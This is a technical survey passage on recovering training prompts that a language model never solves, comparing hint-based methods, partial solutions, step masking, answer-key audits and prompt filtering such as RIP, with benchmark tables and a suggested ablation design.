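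The weakest model lost the most prompts and gained the most from recovering them. But Qwen3-4B gained 1.3 points while recovering only 0.3% of its prompts, so here too the number of recovered prompts doesn't explain the gain. The model still fails in most steps on many prompts that it eventually solves, and hints give it an update on those steps too.

A harder test used 4,500 prompts that the model had never solved during an earlier run. Without hints, Qwen3-4B got worse as training went on, probably because it overfitted to the few prompts it could solve. With hints, it improved steadily. Hints written by the current model worked better than hints from a stronger outside model and hints fixed at the start, even when the fixed ones included ten versions per prompt. The proposed explanation is that the model needs different hints as it learns, so a hint written in advance ends up too weak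 or too strong.

Training with SAGE takes 2.3 times as long as with GRPO. A lighter version raises a prompt's hint level only between passes through the data, if the success rate on the previous pass was below 35%. It takes 1.2 times as long as GRPO and keeps part of the gain.

### Which prompt to train on

Once the model has solved a problem with a hint, the solution can be paired with either the original prompt or the hinted one for training. Rationalization uses the original prompt, since the model will face that one later. SAGE and HiLL use the hinted prompt, because GRPO assumes that responses were generated from the prompt used in training.

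Training with the original prompt pushes the model toward text that it wouldn't have written from that prompt, which can make updates unstable. Training with the hinted prompt may mainly make the model better at using hints. Liao and colleagues compared the two by keeping SAGE's sampling the same and removing the hint only from the training objective, which lowered accuracy from 59.2% to 56.5%.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Teach to Learn*, found evidence of the opposite drawback. In their measurements, hinted and unhinted attempts pushed Qwen3-8B's parameters in nearly perpendicular directions, so progress on one kind of prompt did little for the other. Accuracy rose faster at first when each failed prompt got several hints instead of one, but it later declined with several hints and kept rising with one.

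Their remedy, HATCH, gradually withdraws the hints' influence. Like SAGE, it has one model write hints and solve problems, but it trains on the attempts from all four hints. It multiplies the advantages of the hinted attempts by a weight proportional to

(share of all-failed groups ÷ share of all-failed or mixed groups)^5

capped at 1. The shares come from the unhinted attempts. If 60% of groups are all-failed and 20% are mixed, the fraction in brackets is 0.75 and its fifth power is 0.24. When the two shares have swapped, the result is 0.001, so the hinted attempts hardly count.

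The table gives Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on nine mathematics benchmarks, without hints, over three training runs.

| Weight on hinted attempts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No hints (GRPO) | 47.58% |
| Constant | 44.96% |
| Linear decay | 48.25% |
| Decay in stages | 51.25% |
| Tied to the share of failed groups | 53.76% |

With a constant weight, the hints did more harm than good. This is consistent with the gains from SAGE and HiLL, which also never reduce the weight, because they train on only one hinted group per failed prompt. HATCH keeps four, so hinted attempts make up much more of its training. An engineer who uses hints sparingly may have less need to phase them out.

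Learning to write hints sometimes pushes the shared parameters against the direction that helps with solving. Removing the opposing part of that push accounts for 1.8 points of HATCH's gain, separate from the effect of the weights. The experiments cover only mathematics with reference solutions.

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) combines the two choices. The reinforcement learning uses only unhinted attempts. The model also revises its work while seeing part of the reference solution, and any revision that scores higher than all the unhinted attempts becomes a supervised example, paired with the original prompt. After each pass through the data, the model sees one more segment of a problem's solution if it had no successes on that problem, and one fewer if it had at least one.

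With K attempts, the model is shown less of the solution on average once its success rate passes 1 − 2^(−1/K), which is 8.3% at K = 8. Phan and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model, the time needed to learn a problem with initial success rate p grows as log(1/p), compared with at least 1/p for plain sampling. The proof assumes that a strong enough hint always gives a decent chance of success, and GPT-J's results on GSM8K show that this assumption can fail badly.

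### Do hints that reveal the solution mislead the model?

Wang and colleagues argue against revealing any part of the solution. The discussion of rationalization covered their finding that rewards can rise while MATH-500 accuracy stays flat. They call both complete and partial solutions "answer hints". They think the model earns its reward by completing a solution path it was given, and learns surface patterns or spurious routes instead of how to find a path itself.

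Their alternative is a one-sentence hint, ideally under 20 words, that states the key insight without any of the numbers. Qwen2.5-72B writes a hint for every problem in advance, using the question and its final answer. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, the model tries again with the hint, and the training set pairs the new attempts with the original prompt.

To show that short hints suit the model better, Wang and colleagues tracked the share of each update that took effect. GRPO limits how far one update can change a token's probability, and a token past the limit stops contributing to the update. The effective share fell to about 0.2 with methods that inserted solution text, but stayed close to the level of ordinary GRPO with short hints. Wang and colleagues also shrink the updates from hinted groups in which this share is low or the changes are erratic.

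| Model | GRPO | Partial solutions | Short hints | Short hints with smaller updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.9% | 39.9% | 42.1% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.0% | 30.4% | 32.2% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 11.8% | 12.1% | 12.8% |

These are averages over four mathematics benchmarks. The partial solutions come from BREAD, an earlier method that searches for an opening long enough that some, but not all, attempts succeed. On the Level 5 problems in MATH-500, GRPO and BREAD both scored 58.2% and the full method scored 66.4%, a difference of 11 problems.

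The results support short hints over partial solutions, but they don't show that partial solutions mislead the model. BREAD matched GRPO with one model and beat it by more than a point with the other two. A gap between reward and test accuracy is also weak evidence that they do, because a hint makes the training problem easier, which raises the reward whatever the model learns. Liao and colleagues warn against comparing reward levels across such methods for this reason. Checking whether the reasoning in the hinted solutions was correct would test the claim more directly, but Wang and colleagues do not report such a check.

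Their worked example suggests that some of the successes may come from the extra attempt rather than the hint. The problem concerns numbers that can't be written as ma + nb. The failed attempt used the right counting formula but applied it to values of a and b that share a common factor, where it doesn't hold. The hint pointed to the counting question, which the model had already got right, and the second attempt avoided the error anyway. A fair comparison would give the unhinted model the same number of extra attempts.

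Their training problems were also unusually clean. They kept only the 10,000 problems that Qwen2.5-72B had solved in four attempts out of four, which rules out most faulty reference answers and means the hint writer understood every problem. When no available model can solve a prompt, we can't be as sure that its reference answer is correct or that the hint writer understands it.

Partial solutions do better in other comparisons. *Teach to Learn* tested QuESTA, which shows the model part of a solution and gradually reduces the amount shown. QuESTA scored about the same as HiLL, slightly ahead on the smallest of the three models and slightly behind on the other two. Ding and colleagues got their best results from partial solutions, but they did not test hints that give only a strategy. Whether the model eventually has to solve problems without the hint may matter more than how much the hint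 reveals.

### Keeping the sound steps of a failed attempt

All of these methods start again after a failure and use the failed attempt at most as a clue for the next one. On long tasks, this discards many correct steps. In the earlier chain model, with 20 steps and a 0.9 chance of getting each one right, the average failed run contains about 17.7 correct steps, and failed runs contain 86% of all the correct steps the agent takes.

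*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) recovers such steps from failed agent runs. It masks the wrong steps, keeping them in the model's context but leaving them out of the training objective, and trains on the rest. The model learns from what followed a mistake without learning to make it. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the objective is a sum over the response tokens, so masking only requires setting the terms for the wrong steps to zero.

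Masking the wrong steps in failed runs and training on the rest lets a prompt contribute even if no run ever succeeds, which none of the hint methods can do. But the pipeline then needs a judge that can tell wrong steps from right ones, and a test of the final result can't do that. Suppose an agent repairing a program edits the wrong file at step 6 and spends the next ten steps competently testing that edit. Each of the ten looks sound on its own, but training on them teaches the model to pursue a bad idea thoroughly. A judge that masks too little lets errors into the data, while one that masks too much leaves only routine opening steps, such as listing files, and the data skew toward easy material again, this time within each run.

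The method is also less natural for short mathematical problems, where a wrong step usually invalidates everything after it, so little of the later work can be kept.

### What has to succeed

A remedy can help a prompt with no surviving samples only if it can start without a successful attempt at that prompt. Several methods that learn from failed attempts also need at least one successful attempt.

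| Method | What must succeed | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | One response, with another that fails | – |
| GRPO without hints | One response in the group, with another that fails | – |
| Continuing from points along a correct response | One response | – |
| Hints and partial solutions | One response written with help | A reference answer or solution |
| Rewriting a failed attempt, then checking it | One rewrite | Sometimes a stronger model |
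| Rewriting a policy violation without a check | Nothing | A written principle |
| Masking wrong steps | Nothing | A judge of single steps |
| Treating failures as −1 without a group average | Nothing | – |

With unchecked rewriting and with masking, the quality of the data depends wholly on the rewriter or the judge.

Most engineers will use the methods in the middle rows, which make it easier for a prompt to get a passing sample but don't guarantee one. A prompt still drops out if every hinted response or rewrite fails, as 10% of the questions did when Llama3 was given partial solutions. Dropping these questions may be useful, since a question that the model can't finish from a partial solution may be faulty or far too hard for it.

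Hints can also produce preference pairs for prompts that the model never solves unaided, with the model's failed response as the rejected one and its hinted response as the preferred one. Zhou and colleagues used explanations as preferred responses in this way. If the hinted response is shorter or states its answer early, preference training may reward those features as well as correctness, so the two responses should be similar in length and style before the pair is added to the training data.

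## When leaving a prompt out costs little or helps

Extra samples, hints and repairs all use compute, and each can let weak examples into the training data. They are worthwhile only if the model can learn something from the lost prompt. A prompt with a wrong reference answer or an ambiguous question may have no good response, so losing it does no harm. Other prompts are sound but add little, because the model can learn the same skill from easier ones.

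### Faulty prompts among the lost

Faulty prompts can be rare in a dataset and still make up most of the prompts for which a strong model has no surviving samples. *KisMATH* (2025) reports 11 wrong reference answers and 9 ambiguous questions among 1,000 randomly chosen GSM8K test problems, found where OpenAI's o3 disagreed with the answer key. If a training set of 1,000 prompts had the same 2% of faults, and faulty prompts never had a surviving sample, filtering would remove 20 faulty prompts.

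| Share of sound prompts the model loses | Sound prompts lost | Faulty prompts lost | Faulty share of all lost prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 490 | 20 | 4% |
| 10% | 98 | 20 | 17% |
| 1% | 10 | 20 | 67% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 20 | 95% |

GPT-3.5 had no surviving samples for about half of MATH's Level 5 questions, which corresponds to the first row. Most of those questions were probably sound, since DeepSeekMath-7B-RL solved over 99% of a sample of MATH questions when given enough attempts.

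An audit of a much stronger model gave results closer to the last rows. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined benchmark questions on which the grader had marked every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol wrong. In three benchmarks built from public exercises and examinations, the model was actually wrong in only 4 of 152 such cases. These are test questions, but they were selected by the same rule that defines a zero-survivor prompt.

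Most of the other 148 cases were not faulty prompts, however. The auditors removed 57 questions from the three benchmarks as flawed, which leaves about 91 cases where the grader had rejected a correct answer. In one, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the key gave the equal value √6P/18, but the rule-based grader awarded no credit. An engineer who drops such a prompt loses a good one that could be recovered by fixing the grader. Only the 57 flawed questions support the argument for dropping prompts.

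Fault rates also vary a lot between sources. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) describes an audit of about 38,000 problems from OpenMathReasoning, a collection drawn from an online mathematics forum. The auditor, Qwen3-235B, removed 4,471 of them, or 12%. Some were ambiguous, incomplete, or missing a necessary figure. Others had answers in words, which are hard to check automatically. Because the auditor was a language model, some of the removals may be mistakes.

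### Rechecking with a stronger model

*Magistral* (2025), a report by the French company Mistral on its first reasoning models, describes a filter that uses a stronger model to separate hard problems from faulty ones. It has two passes:

1. Mistral Large 2 writes 16 solutions to each mathematics problem. The team drops problems that it never solves or solves very often.
2. A 24-billion-parameter model trains on the remaining problems with reinforcement learning. The team uses this model only for grading.
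3. The new model writes 16 solutions to every problem in the original set, including those dropped in step 1.
4. The team drops the easiest problems and those still unsolved.
5. It also drops problems where most of the 16 solutions agree on an answer that contradicts the key.

Suppose a hard problem has an acceptance rate of 0.02 with the first model and 0.3 with the second. It then has a 28% chance of getting at least one correct solution in the first pass and a 99.7% chance in the second. A problem with a missing figure will usually fail both passes. The team argues that a single pass with the weaker model would have thrown out many difficult but valid problems.

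The mathematics set shrank from 699,000 problems to 501,000 after checks on format and completeness, and to 38,000 after the difficulty filter. That filter removed easy, unsolved and disputed problems together, so the last figure does not show how many problems the second pass recovered. The grading model learned only from problems that Mistral Large 2 could sometimes solve, so it may be weak on the kinds of problem that the first pass removed completely.

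A pipeline can also verify the answer keys before it estimates difficulty, as *Falcon-H1R* (2026) describes for its reinforcement learning data. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a successor to the model that Rastogi and colleagues trained, gives the most detail. GPT-OSS-120B answers each question once, and a judge model compares the answer with the key, which verifies about 80% of the data. Four more samples for each remaining question verify another 8%, and 16 more for each question still unverified verify another 4%. The procedure averages about 3.7 samples per question and leaves 8% of the data unverified.

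The test is weak in the later stages because a question passes with only one match. If a key contains a mistake that the checking model also makes in 10% of its attempts, the wrong key has an 89% chance of passing over the 21 samples.

### Replacing the answer with the consensus

When samples agree on an answer that contradicts the answer key, an engineer can keep the key, drop the prompt or adopt the samples' answer. The Magistral team drops such problems in mathematics but repairs the tests for code. It runs the solutions collected with each programming problem on all the tests. If the solutions mostly agree on an output and none passes the test, the team changes the expected output to the most common one.

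OpenMathReasoning uses consensus to supply missing answers. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at NVIDIA built it from 540,000 forum problems. The team could extract answers from the forum discussion for 190,000 of these. Another 90,000 had no extractable answer, and 260,000 were proofs that the team had converted into questions with an answer. For each of these 350,000 problems, the team generated up to 32 samples with DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B and treated the most common answer as correct. As with any plain vote, almost no problems drop out.

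Overruling an existing key is riskier, even when two models agree on a different answer. *Physics* (2025), a benchmark of university-level problems, includes a check of 301 problems on which Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B both missed the reference answer. The two models gave the same answer on 168 of them. The team independently derived answers to 157 of these and confirmed only 6 errors in the key. Adopting the models' answer for all 157 would have corrected those 6 errors but replaced 151 sound reference answers. Dropping all 157 problems would also have lost the 151 sound answers.

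The team had already audited the dataset, so unaudited data would contain more wrong keys. Stronger models would also share fewer mistakes. Even so, agreement between two models is a better reason to check a key than to replace it.

### What the GRPO ablation shows

Some of the best-known evidence for dropping hopeless prompts comes from reinforcement learning. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked why GRPO works better than Reinforce, an older and simpler method. Reinforce multiplies each response's update by its reward, here +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. When every response to a prompt is wrong, Reinforce lowers the probability of all of them, whereas GRPO makes no update.

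Two models were trained on about 860,000 mathematics problems, with four responses per prompt. Reinforce was then changed one piece at a time, using Llama-3.2-3B.

| Change to Reinforce | Effect during training |
|---|---|
| Drop all-failed groups | Largest gain in reward |
| Drop all-correct groups | Little help |
| Drop both (Reinforce-Rej) | Slightly better reward still, with more varied output |
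| Drop both and divide by the group's standard deviation | Little further gain |
| Subtract the group's average reward | No gain, and more drift from the starting model |

They concluded that GRPO's main advantage comes from discarding prompts whose responses are all wrong. The next table gives accuracy averaged over three mathematics benchmarks. RAFT here is a form of rejection fine-tuning that draws new samples at every step and trains only on the correct ones. RAFT++ also corrects for how the model has changed since it generated the samples, and limits the size of each update.

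| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4% | 28.5% |

Dropping the unanimous groups improved Qwen by 2.5 points and Llama by 4.3. Llama, the weaker model, probably gained more because more of its groups fail entirely. At an acceptance rate of 0.1, all four samples in a group fail 66% of the time, so most of Reinforce's updates would come from groups with only wrong answers.

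One row of the ablation fits the explanation poorly. Subtracting the group's average cancels the update from an all-failed group, so it should have given most of the benefit of leaving that group out, yet reward did not improve. Subtracting the average also changes the updates from mixed groups. With one success in four, the success is weighted +1.5 instead of +1, and each failure −0.5 instead of −1. These changes might have offset the benefit, but GRPO also subtracts the average and does well.

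The scores are still evidence that updates from failures alone can hurt. They are also evidence against the proposal in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* to use +1 and −1 directly as advantages, which is close to what Reinforce does here. That paper's proof concerns the chance of success on the failed prompt itself. Xiong and colleagues measured accuracy on other problems, and pushing the model away from wrong answers without showing it a right one may lower that accuracy.

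The ablation does not rule out that correct responses to those prompts would have helped, because no version of the experiment included any. SAGE and HiLL used hints to obtain such responses, and both beat GRPO, although their extra attempts may account for part of the gains. Together, the results suggest that skipping an all-failed group is better than training on it as it stands, and that helping the model reach a correct response is better still.

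Partial credit is another way to get an update from a group of failures. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the base model failed all eight attempts at 823 of the 5,584 MATH training problems. A judge scores the steps of each response, so even eight wrong answers get a range of rewards. Training on the judge's scores alone matched training on the answer key on the full training set, but it did worse on the 1,758 problems that the model solved at most three times in eight. The judge replaced the key for every response in that run, so the result does not isolate the effect on all-failed groups. It suggests that judges are least reliable as a substitute for the key on hard problems.

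### Choosing prompts by their worst responses

In open-ended chat, removing prompts has produced large gains. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, filtered real user requests for direct preference optimisation. For each prompt, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 64 responses, and a reward model picked the best as the preferred response and the worst as the rejected one. Their method, Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), keeps a prompt only if it meets three conditions:

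- The rejected response has a reward above the median for all prompts.
- The rejected response is longer than the median.
- The gap in reward between the two responses is smaller than the median.

RIP filters prompts on the reasoning that an unclear prompt leads to responses that are poor and very uneven in quality. The table compares training on all prompts with training on only the prompts RIP kept. On all three benchmarks, language models judge answers to user requests.

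| Model and data | Prompts | AlpacaEval2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | – | 20.9 | 21.3 | 33.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all prompts | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RIP | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, all prompts | 40,000 | 54.3 | 70.5 | 55.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, RIP | 17,725 | 67.7 | 82.9 | 58.8 |

Yu and colleagues chose the 8B model's cut-offs after trying several, which may have inflated its scores. They reused the same cut-offs for the 70B model, where the gains were as large or larger on two of the benchmarks. Unfiltered data did worse than filtered data at every size they tried, so the benefit didn't come from training on fewer prompts. A filter in which Llama-3.1-405B judged only the prompts did worse than RIP on all three benchmarks.

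GPT-4 rated 31.6% of the original prompts as low quality and none of those that RIP kept. RIP also removed every prompt that GPT-4 had declined to answer in at least one of three attempts, 12.3% of the total. Some of those would be legitimate requests on sensitive subjects, like the nurse's question about insulin. RIP filters on the worst of 64 responses, so a single short refusal can be enough to remove a prompt. A model that refuses 2% of the time has a 73% chance of refusing at least once in 64 responses. Yu and colleagues found that prompts with a large reward gap often concerned coding, software or other technical subjects, and were not necessarily poor.

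The same rule would work badly for mathematics with an answer key. There, prompts with both right and wrong responses have the largest possible reward gap, and GRPO learns most from them. RIP's results therefore support dropping unclear requests, but they offer little guidance on dropping hard problems.

### Does training on easy prompts help with hard ones?

A sound prompt is cheap to lose if easier prompts teach the same thing. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared models trained on easy questions with models trained on hard ones, testing both on hard questions only. They measured

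share of the gap recovered = (accuracy after easy training − accuracy with no training) ÷ (accuracy after hard training − accuracy with no training)

With Llama-2-70B, training on easy data usually recovered 70% to 100% of the gap on science, general knowledge and arithmetic questions. On college science questions, it even worked better than training on hard data once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. Responses to hard prompts that pass the filter can also contain more mistakes, since more of them pass by luck.

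Transfer weakened as the difference in difficulty grew. On a college science test, eighth-grade questions recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade questions 57%. The experiments also used few examples, about ten in the prompt or 160 for fine-tuning. Hase and colleagues think the easy examples drew out knowledge the model already had. Drawing out existing knowledge would not help with a prompt the model fails because it lacks the skill.

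Later work found less transfer. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models. They divided each of six datasets into ten levels, fine-tuned seven models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Transfer shrank as the training and test levels got further apart, and fine-tuning on a distant level sometimes left a model worse than before.

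Their measure is closer to what a filter removes, since acceptance rates also depend on what models find hard. They found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, mostly correlated weakly with it. The difference in measures cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Hase and colleagues also tried a model-based measure and got similar results. Another possible reason is that the share recovered is a ratio. If training on hard data raises accuracy from 40% to 44% and training on easy data raises it to 43%, easy data recovers 75% of the gap, even though neither raises accuracy much.

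Results from reinforcement learning also conflict. According to Kordi and colleagues, Pikus and colleagues (2025) found that training with GRPO on only the hardest examples beat training on all the data, while Sun and colleagues (2024) found that training on only easy tasks can beat training on all of them. The model in the GRPO experiments must have sometimes solved some of the hardest examples, or it would have learned nothing from them.

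Moshkov and colleagues provide a more practical comparison. After fine-tuning on all of OpenMathReasoning, they trained further on a harder subset, which kept only solutions of at least 5,000 tokens to problems that Qwen2.5-Math-72B had solved in at most 30% of 32 attempts. Two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, had written the solutions, so the subset could include problems that the 72B model had never solved. Accuracy on recent competition problems changed as follows.

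| Model size | Written reasoning only | Reasoning with code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | +3.1 | +0.4 |
| 7 billion | +1.2 | −0.4 |
| 14 billion | +2.3 | −1.2 |

They left this stage out for their 32-billion-parameter model because some results got worse. The extra training and longer solutions could explain part of the gains, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of hard problems. It does agree with the DART results, in which adding responses to hard questions improved strong models by one point or less.

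A filter's value can also change as the model that writes the data improves. Moshkov and colleagues first kept only solutions whose code did something new and important, which cut 1.2 million solutions to 15,000. When a better model wrote the next set, the same rule made results worse, so they checked only that each solution used code and reached the correct answer.

### Testing whether a loss matters

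An engineer can find out whether losing certain prompts is harmful by recovering some of them and training on them. The first step is to take a random sample of, say, 200 lost prompts and have a much stronger model attempt each one several times. A person then reads some of its successes and some or all of its failures. Where possible, this should be the person who wrote the question. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) sent every question that no model had solved back to its author for another review.

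Each prompt then falls into one of three groups:

- **Faulty prompt.** The question or its answer is wrong, so the engineer repairs it or leaves it out.
- **Faulty check.** The original model had a correct response that the check rejected, so the engineer fixes the check and filters the stored samples again.
- **Sound but hard.** The stronger model solves it with valid reasoning, and the original model does not.

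If 60 of the 200 are sound but hard, the true share among all lost prompts is probably between 24% and 36%. When that share is very small, further work is unlikely to be worthwhile. Otherwise the engineer has the stronger model solve the rest of the lost prompts too, and fine-tunes three copies of the base model:

| Copy | Training data |
|---|---|
| A | The survivors |
| B | The survivors, plus the stronger model's solutions to the rescued prompts |
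| C | The survivors, plus the same number of the stronger model's solutions to prompts that already had survivors |

B should be compared with C as well as A, because B has more data than A and some of it comes from a better model. C has both advantages too, so a difference between B and C comes mainly from the rescued prompts. Each rescued prompt should supply about as many examples as an ordinary prompt, since Tong and colleagues gained almost nothing on MATH from a single response per missed question.

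The test problems should be new, and the engineer should report results separately for each difficulty level, since a gain on hard problems can hide a loss on easy ones. On a test of 500 problems, a one-percentage-point difference is five problems, so the comparison needs several thousand problems or several training runs per copy. If B beats C on the hard problems, the filter was removing useful prompts. If they score about the same, the engineer can leave those prompts out of the current round and try them again with the next model.
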